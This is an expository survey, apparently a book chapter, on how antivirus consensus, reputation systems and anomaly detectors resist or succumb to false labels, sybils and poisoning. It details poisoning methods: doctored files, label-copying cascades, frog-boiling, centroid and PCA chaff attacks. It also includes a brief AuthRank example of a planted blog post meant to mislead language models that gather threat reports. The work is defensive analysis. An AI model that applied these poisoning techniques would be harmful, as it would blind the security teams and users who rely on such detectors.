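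A German computer magazine tested how often antivirus companies copied each other's detections. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky to label it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines detected the file as malware. Kaspersky then ran a larger test, which it described in *On the way to better testing* (2010) on its own site, Securelist. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, other companies detected all ten falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies detecting the same file.

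Securelist gives no figures for the other ten files, which could have shown how many detections appear when there is nothing to copy. It says some companies may have flagged files because their own detection rules were aggressive. The maximum of 14 also makes the copying look more uniform than it was. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a response from the rival company ESET, pointed out that several companies had detected only one or two of the files. ESET itself had detected none.

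Even so, an analyst from each company soon signed a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, accepting that false detections could spread between vendors. Both companies blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. A magazine might use a million files, too many to check individually, and treat a file as malicious if several products detected it. A product then lost points for correctly ignoring a clean file that others had flagged, so companies had a reason to copy labels without verifying them.

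### Doctored files and a disputed accusation

Five years later, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) reported an accusation that Kaspersky had gone much further. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that the company had secretly tricked competitors into treating important files as malicious. They said this went on for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals for copying.

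In the method they described, an engineer would insert malicious code into a common piece of software and upload the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Other companies' engines would rightly flag the doctored file, so the method did not depend on a false verdict from Kaspersky. If the file closely resembled the original, those engines might then also block the clean version on customers' computers. As in the attack on SpamBayes, a correct label on the attacker's example leads to a wrong verdict on something similar.

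Somebody has carried out attacks of this kind. Dennis Batchelder, a Microsoft research director, told Reuters that many customers complained in March 2013 after Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer code. He took about six hours to discover that someone had put malicious code into a legitimate file. His team then found thousands of altered files. AVG's former chief technology officer described about four waves of bad samples a year over four years, ending in early 2013. Avast also found doctored network drivers.

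The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected malware writers. Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations false, blamed disgruntled former employees, and said that an unknown source had also caused false detections in its own products in 2012. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails that seemed to support the story, Kaspersky (2015) replied that they might not be genuine. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who copied. His account suggests that tests like the one in 2010 took place, but testing with useless files is very different from sabotage with printer software.

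Several companies responded by becoming less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. AVG set up filters for doctored samples. Security executives told Reuters that false detections had become much less of a problem by 2015.

### Ten labellers, one vote

Copying did not disappear, however. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues scanned about 14,000 files every day for over a year and found that some engines on VirusTotal did not analyse files in depth and easily produced false detections. According to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), Zhu's team also identified five groups of engines that changed their verdicts at similar times, and concluded that copying was widespread. Timing alone can't prove copying, because two engines may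 react at different speeds to the same outside blacklist. Whether engines copy each other or share a blacklist hardly matters to someone counting votes, since a false entry in the blacklist would mislead both engines.

Engines can also agree for legitimate commercial reasons. One company may own several products or license its engine to others. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware data sets, included 11 antivirus products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree.

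The effect on a majority vote can be large. Suppose that ten products each mislabel a clean file 10% of the time, and that a system calls a file malicious if at least six of them do. If their errors are independent, the chance of six or more errors on the same file is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. If all ten copy one source, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single product. The table gives the results when only some of them share a source and the rest are independent:

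| Products that share one source | Chance that the majority mislabels a clean file | Independent sources an attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 4 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 2 |
| 6 or more | 10% | 1 |

Six copies are therefore as bad as ten, because they decide the vote however careful the other four products are.

A per-source cap has the same problem. If ten accounts in the login example copy their verdicts from one dishonest source, that source does as much damage as a thief with ten stolen accounts. The cap limits each copy to five verdicts, though its designers believe it limits the original source. Accuracy weights don't solve this, since ten copies of an accurate source all earn a high weight. The overall cap of 1 in log-odds still works because it doesn't depend on the number of sources.

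The natural remedy is to give a group of related sources one vote between them. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) does this in a program that combines antivirus verdicts to identify a malicious file's family. If two or more related products give the same label, the program counts it as one vote. By default, it describes how a file behaves only when at least five unrelated products agree. Joyce and colleagues compiled the groups from known ownership, licensing and sharing agreements, but acknowledge that products also agree for other, poorly understood reasons.

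Counting the products that license BitDefender's engine as a single vote can also give them too little weight, because many add their own detection technology and their agreement carries some independent information. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since accurate labellers should agree on the truth anyway. Kaspersky's demonstration used this principle: a company that flags a harmless file only after a competitor has falsely labelled it has probably not examined the file. A security team could run the same test privately by planting a few harmless test cases with false labels in one feed and watching whether the labels appear in others. It would have to keep those cases out of any system that learns or blocks automatically.

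### Who supplies the labels for the next detector

Many malware detectors based on machine learning use antivirus verdicts as training labels, so an attacker who deceives an antivirus engine can also poison the detectors that learn from it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested this with a tool that creates files antivirus software mislabels. The researchers added these files to a detector's training data to change its verdict on selected malicious or harmless files. The attack worked when Microsoft Defender supplied the labels. This was a laboratory test, and there is no evidence that criminals have used the attack.

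The researchers also tried combining labels from 13 engines, calling a file benign only if all 13 did. An attacker must then deceive every engine to get a malicious file labelled benign, but needs only one false alarm to get a clean file labelled malicious. The rule also makes accidental false alarms more common. If each engine independently mislabelled 1% of clean files, the combined label would be wrong for 12% of them. As with the uneven caps, designers have to decide which kind of error does more harm.

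Sources that don't copy each other may still be unable to confirm each other's verdicts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on about 67,500 "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, mostly because antivirus engines detect malware in the accompanying code, while another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged only 7%. Requiring two of the three to agree before blocking a skill would make it harder for an attacker to get a harmless one blocked, but it would also let many malicious ones through.

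False labels can also appear in written reports. Some security teams now use language models to collect public reports about threats, and *AuthRank* (2025) proposes scoring the credibility of each source to protect these systems. The paper includes an invented blog post in which an attacker, posing as a security executive, declares a suspicious web address harmless. The attacker cites as evidence that none of 98 engines on VirusTotal has flagged the address. The lack of flags is not evidence of safety if nobody has examined the address yet, though a reader could mistake it for 98 independent votes.

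## The Influence Limiter: influence earned by a record of accuracy

PhishTank and Cloudmark gave more influence to people whose past reports had proved right, but neither had a way to measure how much harm those people might later do with it. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a method that quantifies that harm. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict from other people's ratings whether a user will like a book, a film or a website. Someone selling a product may open false accounts on such a system and praise the product from all of them.

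The method is based on prediction markets, in which traders bet on an event and profit if they move the price towards the eventual outcome. A trader who keeps moving the price the wrong way runs out of money and can't move it any more. The Influence Limiter gives each rater a small imaginary budget that works the same way.

### How a rating moves the prediction

The designers choose n, the number of false identities the system should withstand, and c, the total damage they will accept from all n together. Every new rater starts with a budget of c/n.

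Suppose that members of an invented service rate suspicious files one after another, and that a laboratory later establishes whether each file was malicious (1) or harmless (0). For each rating, the system does the following:

1. It takes the current prediction p and calculates q, the prediction it would make if it trusted the new rating completely.
2. It sets the rater's influence β equal to the rater's budget R, or to 1 if the budget is larger than 1.
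3. It moves the prediction part of the way: new prediction = (1 − β)·p + β·q.
4. When the truth y arrives, it updates the budget: new R = R + β·[(p − y)² − (q − y)²].

The bracketed term is the squared error that the rating would have removed at full influence. It is negative if the rating would have added error.

With n = 100 and c = 1, each budget starts at 0.01. Assume that the prediction for every file starts at 0.5 and that a fully trusted rating would move it to 0.9 or 0.1. A correct rating then removes 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 of error and multiplies a small budget by 1.24. A false one adds 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 and multiplies the budget by 0.44. The table follows an honest rater who is always right and an attacker who always lies. They rate separate files, all of them malicious:

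| Rating | Honest rater's budget | Prediction after the rating | Attacker's budget | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0100 | 0.504 | 0.0100 | 0.496 |
| 2nd | 0.0124 | 0.505 | 0.0044 | 0.498 |
| 3rd | 0.0154 | 0.506 | 0.0019 | 0.499 |
| 10th | 0.069 | 0.528 | below 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 20th | 0.60 | 0.738 | below 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 23rd | 1.14 | 0.900 | below 0.0001 | 0.500 |

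The honest rater has full influence after 22 correct ratings. The attacker's lies add about 0.007 to the total error, however long they continue.

A rater who is right 90% of the time would typically need about 41 ratings to reach full influence. Below an accuracy of about 79%, a rater's budget shrinks in the long run, even though the ratings still contain some information, because the assumed jump to 0.9 treats them as more reliable than they are. If the system moved only to 0.7 for a rater with 70% accuracy, that rater's budget would grow, but reaching full influence would take more than 200 ratings.

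This scoring method also gives little credit for the easy votes that let people build good records on PhishTank with little effort. If 97% of submissions are phishing sites, a sensible prediction starts at 0.97. Suppose a "phish" vote would move it to 0.99. A correct vote removes 0.0008 of error and a wrong one adds 0.0392, so someone who votes "phish" on everything slowly loses their budget. A sybil who waits for a trusted member to vote and then repeats the verdict also earns little, because a prediction already at 0.9 has only 0.01 of error left to remove.

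### Why the damage cannot exceed c

The proof takes four steps:

1. No budget falls below zero. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so a rating can cost at most β, and β is never larger than the budget.
2. A rating helps at least as much as the budget records. The new prediction is a blend of p and q, and the squared error of a blend is never more than the same blend of the two squared errors. The error actually removed is therefore at least β·[(p − y)² − (q − y)²], which is the change in the budget.
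3. Over all items, the error that one identity removes, minus the error it adds, is at least its final budget minus its starting budget. Since the final budget is not negative, the net damage is at most c/n.
4. Each rating is a separate step in the prediction, so the effects of n identities add up, and together they do at most n × c/n = c of net damage.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call a system with this property (n, c)-robust. The property doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. They also point out that a rater who wants to maximize influence does best by rating honestly.

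The proof covers an attacker who first earns influence and then spends it. Suppose that a sybil rates 22 files correctly, reaches a budget of 1.14 and then starts to call malicious files harmless:

| Lie | Budget before | Prediction for the malicious file | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2nd | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 4th | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

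If the sybil never stops lying, the damage adds up to about 1.04. But the 22 correct ratings had removed 1.49, so the predictions are still better in total than they would have been without this account.

That is less reassuring when the account is stolen, because the owner's years of accurate work count towards the net figure and the thief can use the influence they earned. After another hundred correct ratings, the budget in the example would be 25.1, enough for 44 lies in a row at full influence. Designers could avoid this by also capping the budget, say at 2, which would leave a thief two lies at full influence and a third at 0.88. The proof still holds, because the cap only makes a budget smaller. An honest rater would lose little influence, except after a run of mistakes.

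### The price in lost information

While an honest newcomer's budget is small, the system ignores most of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the information lost from each honest rater, summed over all items, is O(log(n/c)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of n/c. The next table applies the file example to different values of n, with c = 1 and a rater who is always right:

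| Sybils the system must withstand | Starting budget | Correct ratings before full influence | Error the rater could have removed but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 43 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 65 | 14.0 |

Each time the number of sybils grows a hundredfold, an honest rater needs another 21 or 22 ratings to earn influence. That is a small addition for a rater who contributes thousands, but many of PhishTank's occasional voters would have gained hardly any influence.

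A cleverer algorithm could not do much better. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved a matching lower bound: in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust method must discard information of the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. If a hundred sybils rate by tossing coins, one or two of them will probably get their first six ratings right. Among a million, about one will get the first twenty right. The system therefore has to discount an honest expert's ratings until the expert's record is too good to be explained by luck.

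This also means that no useful system can withstand unlimited sybils. With enough accounts, an attacker will have some that reach any required record length by chance, so the requirement has to grow without end and the system ends up discarding everything that honest raters say. The designers must limit n from outside, with fees, identity checks or accounts that only an employer can create. In a SOC with twenty analysts (n = 20) and c = 1, an analyst would reach full influence after 14 correct verdicts on uncertain cases.

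*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) contains a related result for a broad class of recommenders. If a user has already rated m products and manipulators supply a share r of the system's data, then

distortion ≤ (1/m) × ln(1/(1 − r))

The user's own ratings gradually reveal which part of the data resembles their taste. With m = 10, the limit is about 0.01 when r, the false share of the data, is 10%, and 0.46 when it is 99%. This limit, too, grows without bound as r approaches 1, but an attacker has to multiply the amount of false data many times over to raise it much.

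### What the guarantee assumes

The budget changes only when the correct answer becomes known. In a recommender, that happens when the user watches the film and rates it. In a SOC that doesn't audit closed alerts, an attacker would lose budget only for lies that failed to get an alert closed. The guarantee also no longer holds if the system treats the majority's verdict as the truth, since an attacker could influence that verdict too.

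Analysts may also find it hard to earn a budget. If one alert in ten thousand is a true attack and the prediction starts at 0.0001, a correct "benign" verdict reduces the error by at most 0.00000001. An analyst who clears everything therefore earns almost no credit, but neither does a careful analyst doing routine work. Careful analysts could build a record only on the few alerts whose prediction is uncertain.

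The limiter is also vulnerable when raters can supply the items they rate, as spammers could do to earn trust from Cloudmark. An attacker could write 22 new malicious programs, upload them and be the first to label them correctly. The formula credits the attacker with removing 1.49 of error, although without the attacker there would have been no such files to misjudge. The attacker can then use that credit to mislabel files that matter. The proof remains correct, because it compares predictions with and without the attacker's ratings on the same list of items, but the attacker has supplied some of those items. Designers could refuse credit for items that come from the rater, though an attacker could get around the rule by uploading them from a second account.

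Damage here also includes only immediate damage. Suppose an attacker rates a file just before an honest member does, and the system therefore treats the honest rating as a repetition and gives it little weight. The system penalizes the attacker for the small change their own rating made, but not for spoiling the honest rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge this gap and think it is more serious in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker who knows the filtering algorithm can work out in advance how a rating will affect later predictions.

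*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) closed the gap for a narrower problem, in which honest agents report data drawn from an unknown distribution and attackers may insert false data before, between or after the honest reports. Kutty and Sami show that, under certain conditions, moving a false report from before an honest one to after it does not make the attacker look worse by the system's own measure. The worst case is therefore an attack that comes after all the honest reports, so the bound on immediate damage is enough.

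Their conditions are demanding. The system must start from a correct prior, and after each item it must learn the true parameter of the distribution; a single outcome is not enough. For an alert rule that is right 3% of the time, the system must learn the 3% figure itself. They also need the market to have a property that they believe holds but have not proved in general.

The constants are large too. Their limit on the information lost from an honest agent is

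2 + 8/a + (8/(3a)) × ln(1 + e⁻ʳ)

where r is the agent's starting reputation and a is a constant of at most 1/8. The damage from one identity is at most ln(1 + eʳ)/a. To keep a hundred identities to a total damage of 1, r must be about −6.7, and the limit on lost information comes to about 209. Since one report can improve a prediction by at most 1 on their scale, the guarantee promises nothing to an honest agent who makes fewer than 209 reports. The actual loss may be far smaller.

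Finally, the method adds up errors as if they were all equally serious. A lie that moves the prediction for an intrusion from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.56 to the total, as much as 56 lies that each add 0.01 to the error on a trivial file. With c = 1, the bound allows one such lie about an intrusion, and a sybil who has earned influence on trivial files can use it to tell more.

Designers could weight each item's error by its importance. If a file on a critical server counts as 1 and an ordinary file as 0.01, the proof still works for weighted damage. But a correct rating on an ordinary file would multiply the rater's budget by only 1.0024, so a rater would need about 1,900 such ratings to reach full influence. Honest raters who mostly see ordinary files would have to wait as long as the attacker.

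### Christiano's protocol: honest users who do not know each other

The Influence Limiter serves one user, or a group that receives the same predictions, and learns about each rater over many items. In a large online market, a buyer may never hear from the same reviewer twice. Christiano (2016) addressed this harder case in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* and proved a guarantee that holds even if most users are malicious.

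In each round, a user accepts or refuses an opportunity to deal with a merchant, a website or another user. Refusing gives a payoff of zero. Accepting gives a payoff between −1 and 1, which only that user observes and reports. Honest users' own experience serves as the ground truth, in place of a laboratory's findings.

Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned if they had known each other from the start and had dealt only with one another. When they judge merchants or films, the comparison group also includes the best set of these. As Christiano (2014) put it in an earlier version of the paper, for N users, T rounds and payoffs between −ρ and ρ,

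honest payoff ≥ ideal payoff − constant × ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

The inequality holds on average for every possible group of honest users at once. Two groups with opposite tastes can therefore both benefit from the same system, and nobody has to identify the honest users.

The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should deal with each other. All the probabilities start at 1. After every round, a learning algorithm proposes for each pair a "join" rate J and a "cut" rate C, and the system updates the probability P:

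new P = (1 − J − C)·P + J

For a pair with J = 0.05 and C = 0.20, P falls from 1 to 0.80, then to 0.65, and settles at J/(J + C) = 0.20. If a group could do much better by joining its members together and cutting off outsiders, the learning algorithm would find rates that move the table in that direction. The proof shows that, in the long run, no group can still do much better this way.

The loss per honest user doesn't depend on the size of the community. If k = T/N and a share α of users are honest, the loss is of the order of ρ × k^(2/3)/α, which grows more slowly than k. Suppose that pairs meet at random, that a round between two honest users is worth 0.5 in total, and that ρ and the unknown constant are both 1. The guaranteed payoff then becomes positive once k exceeds 512 if half the users are honest, but only once k exceeds 8 million if a tenth are. The guarantee still holds when most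 users are malicious, but a small honest minority may wait a very long time before its guaranteed payoff becomes positive.

It also needs verifiable identities and one of three conditions: the users can pay each other, only one side of each interaction has anything to gain or lose, or the two sides can expect equal payoffs before they interact. Each added malicious user can harm the honest ones by an amount on the order of ρ × k^(2/3). Christiano (2017) acknowledges in his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, that an attacker with enough accounts can therefore still do great harm. He suggests charging an entry fee and sharing it among users to cover the damage, but leaves the design as an open problem. He also proves a tighter bound for systems that know who is connected to whom, as long as honest people have few links to malicious ones.

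According to Christiano's comparison with the Influence Limiter, the 2014 protocol can handle sources that a user encounters only once, but it allows more damage per sybil. He also shows that any protocol must allow a loss of at least order ρ × √k per dishonest user. Ignoring constants, the factor at k = 1,000 is about 32, compared with 100 for his own protocol, so there is room for improvement.

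The way the protocol explores may be the largest obstacle to using it in security work. The system learns nothing from an opportunity it refuses, so P never drops below a minimum. With the settings used in the proof, that minimum is k^(−1/3), or 10% at k = 1,000. A buyer can afford an occasional bad purchase to find out whether a merchant has improved, but a company could not safely accept a tenth of the connections from addresses it believed to be hostile. The protocol also has to solve a large optimisation problem in every round, and the running time grows faster than the square of the number of users.

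### Tournesol: a limited pull for every voter

Some systems never receive a correct answer to check judgments against. Tournesol, a non-profit project, asks volunteers to judge online videos, and no later result shows how good a video really was. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author from the Tournesol Association, studies this kind of vote, called sparse because most voters judge only a few of the many items. Some items may have no honest voters, and a single attacker then completely controls both their average and their median, even though statisticians usually recommend the median for resisting extreme values.

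Their answer is the quadratically regularised median. For votes θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the score of an item is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

The first term pulls the score towards a default of zero, and each vote pulls it towards itself with the same strength, however extreme the vote is. The pulls balance where

z = L × (votes above z − votes below z)

unless z comes to rest exactly on a vote. Removing one voter changes the balance by at most one vote, so it moves the score by at most L. F malicious voters can move it by at most F × L.

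With L = 0.1, this works out as follows:

| Votes on one item | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker at +10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 honest voters at +2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 30 honest voters at +2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 30 honest voters at +2, 15 attackers at −10 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |

This protection also limits honest voters, since twenty of them must agree before the score reaches +2. A smaller L gives more protection but requires more voters. The ordinary median does better in the last row, where honest voters outnumber the attackers, but it fails badly in the first row.

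Allouah and colleagues call their complete method Mehestan. It also puts voters on a common scale, because some people score everything harshly and others generously. It recovers the true preferences if all voters share them, enough people score each item, and every two voters have scored some of the same items differently. The researchers conjecture that no method with a fixed limit per voter could do the same when only a majority shares those preferences.

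Unlike the Influence Limiter, this method doesn't need known correct answers, a record of accuracy or an estimate of the number of sybils. However, it limits influence on each item separately, so one false account can shift a thousand items by 0.1 each, a total of 100. The method also doesn't adjust influence for accuracy, so the false account can do the same to every new item, and an expert never gains influence.

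To set a learned prior with the regularised median, a SOC could ask each analyst to score a rule once, in log-odds, with the starting belief as the default. At L = 0.05, an attacker would need twenty accounts to move the prior by 1. Ten honest analysts who all agreed that the rule was worthless could move it by only 0.5, so a small team would have to choose a larger L, which would also let each stolen account move the prior further.

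## Anomaly detectors that retrain on accepted traffic

An anomaly detector can learn from events that nobody has judged, whereas Tournesol's scores change only when somebody votes. The detector builds a model of normal behaviour and raises an alert when an event differs too much from that model. Because normal behaviour changes, the owners retrain the model regularly, usually on the events that raised no alert. This gives an accepted event the same effect as a "false alarm" verdict, so an attacker can supply corrections by sending traffic that the detector accepts.

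Analysts' verdicts can also enter the training data. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Airbus's cybersecurity division that scores how unusual each event is and links related events together. If an analyst marks an alert as a false alarm, the system stores it and drops later alerts that closely resemble it. When similar false alarms accumulate, they also become training data.

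Dey and colleagues warn that continual retraining exposes a detector to "frog-boiling", in which an intruder introduces traces of an attack little by little until the detector treats the whole attack as normal. They propose having analysts judge suspicious cases. That helps only if some step of the attack looks unusual enough to reach an analyst, and a careful attacker keeps every step below that level.

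### A limit on each day's change

Suppose a detector watches how much data a server uploads each hour. It keeps a running average, currently 100 megabytes, and accepts any upload within 50 megabytes of it. Each accepted upload moves the average 1/100 of the way toward that upload's size. An intruder who controls the server wants to upload 300 megabytes in a single hour. An upload of 150 megabytes is just within the limit and raises the average by 0.5. The next upload can therefore be 150.5 megabytes, and the one after that 151. After 300 hours, or less than two weeks, the average has reached 250 megabytes and the detector accepts the upload of 300.

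The designers might respond by limiting how far the model can move in a day. In the login example, suppose that corrections can lower the prior by at most 0.05 in log-odds a day. An attacker who uses the full allowance lowers it by 3 in 60 days. The table compares this with a design that also has a total limit of 1, measured from a starting value that never changes:

| Day | Shift with a daily limit only | Strongest evidence it can hide | Shift with a total limit as well | Strongest evidence it can hide |
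|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Halving the daily limit would only delay the day 60 result to day 120. A daily limit is still useful if someone compares the prior with its starting value every week, because the prior can move by at most 0.35 between comparisons.

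### A centre and a radius

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a detector like the one on the server, but with many measurements for each event. The detector treats an event as a point x and keeps the average c of n stored points. It accepts x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance from the centre and r is a fixed radius. The detector learns only from the points it accepts. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because an attacker could otherwise poison that too.

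The attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its data. The best single step is to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The centre then moves that way, and the attacker repeats the step from the new edge. Progress D is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii. In the upload example, D had to reach 3.

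If the detector never discards old data, each new point counts for less than the one before. After i attack points,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Most detectors discard old data, since they need to follow real changes. They might drop the oldest point, a random one or the one nearest to the new arrival, or they might subtract the current average in place of any particular point. With the last rule, the attacker gets

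D = i/n

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is about as easy to exploit. With 1,000 stored points, the attacker needs the following numbers:

| Displacement in radii | Attack points if the memory is fixed | Attack points if the detector keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | at least 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | at least 19,086 |
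| 5 | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

Keeping everything protects well against distant targets but hardly at all against near ones.

Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on a detector that stores 100 points and drops the one nearest to each new point. The attacks still moved the centre at a steady pace, although this rule seems safer because each new point replaces the one most similar to it. With two measurements per point, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything. With a hundred measurements, it was faster than against the averaging rule, because an attacker can then place a new point far from the one it replaces.

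### When ordinary traffic pulls the centre back

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) had already reported a result for the averaging rule that is more encouraging for defenders. It covers an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the new data, while the rest is ordinary traffic.

An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An ordinary point pulls it back towards the start by D/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D. After i points of both kinds, the average displacement is

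E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] × ν/(1 − ν)

which never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half by a full radius. If the intruder in the upload example supplied only a fifth of the readings, the average would settle at 112.5 megabytes, and the detector would accept uploads up to 162.5.

An attacker gains little by prolonging the attack. With 1,000 stored points and an attacker share of 15%, the average displacement is 0.10 after 1,000 new points and 0.16 after 3,000, and it can never exceed 0.176. Storing more points slows the displacement but doesn't change the limit.

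The theorem assumes that the detector starts from clean data and accepts every ordinary point, and that ordinary points arrive independently with their mean fixed at the original centre. The fixed mean rules out real changes in ordinary traffic, which are the reason for retraining.

The result is also an average over many possible runs, so the centre can sometimes be slightly beyond the limit. With 1,000 stored points and a 15% share, the theorem allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.027 radii.

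A bigger restriction is that most of the data must come from someone other than the attacker. This is realistic for a detector that pools traffic from all visitors to a busy website, but not for a profile of a single server or account. An intruder who has taken over the server or account can supply all of its activity, which makes ν equal to 1 and removes the limit.

### Adding a limit on false alarms

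As the centre moves, the detector starts to reject some ordinary points on the far side. Those points no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard in the 2012 paper. If the detector rejects more than a share α of ordinary traffic, the owners restore the original centre. They also assume that ordinary traffic is symmetric around that centre along the direction of the attack. The average displacement then stays below

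(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 15% of the traffic, this is 0.176 if the detector rejects no ordinary points, 0.182 if α is 0.5%, and 0.47 if α is 20%. So a strict limit on false alarms preserves almost all of the earlier guarantee.

To apply the limit, the owners have to know how many of the rejected events were harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, and estimating the false alarm rate before the detector learns from the data. However, the owners can't tell from the rate alone why false alarms have risen. If the cause is a real change in ordinary behaviour, the guard restores an outdated centre, and the false alarms continue until somebody intervenes.

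### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew a sample of 2,950. Their attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security with real attacks. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

In one test, the attacker supplied all the new data, and the detector kept 250 requests, replacing the stored request nearest to each new one. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or about 5 to 88, before the detector accepted the exploit. The attack progressed about half as fast as theory predicts for the averaging rule, partly because the attacker had to send real requests and could not always place a point where it would do the most damage.

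For an attacker with a limited share, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each exploit lay outside the accepted region and calculated the necessary share from the theorem. These are four of the twenty:

| Exploit | Distance outside the region, in radii | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
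| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

They then simulated the attack for the nearest and farthest exploits, using the averaging rule. The WebDAV attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The WebAdmin attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. In both cases, the theory predicted well the share of traffic at which the attack began to succeed. In a separate test, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough for normal operation to continue.

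All twenty exploits lay within a fifth of a radius of the accepted region, so a small displacement was enough. Even a detector that kept everything would have offered little more protection, as the first row of the earlier table shows. The attacker would still have to supply between a twentieth and a seventh of all requests, which would be hard on a popular site but easy on a quiet one.

### Chaff in a backbone network

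Other detectors learn how measurements vary together. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley and Intel attacked one that monitored Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 hubs. They used traffic measured every five minutes on 54 of the network's links.

Traffic on many links rises and falls together, for instance with the time of day. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most, and this detector treated the top four as normal variation. It removed the variation along those four directions from each new measurement and raised an alert if the remainder was large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, normally leaves a large remainder on the links along its route.

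In the experiment, the attacker controlled one hub and sent meaningless extra traffic, called chaff, along the planned route during the week before the attack. The amount varied widely so that PCA would treat variation along this route as normal. In the simpler version, the attacker randomly added either nothing or a fixed amount. A more effective version added more chaff when traffic at the hub was already heavy. When the flood came the following week, more of it fell within the variation PCA treated as normal, and the remainder was smaller.

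| Extra traffic on the poisoned links | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Growing by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

As the last row shows, a limit on weekly growth can achieve little, because traffic allowed to grow by 5% a week can increase more than twelvefold in a year. Rubinstein and colleagues found that treating more than four directions as normal did not defend against poisoning.

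In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) replaced PCA with a method from robust statistics that is less sensitive to extreme readings when finding the normal directions. The new detector, also called ANTIDOTE, withstood the poisoning much better.

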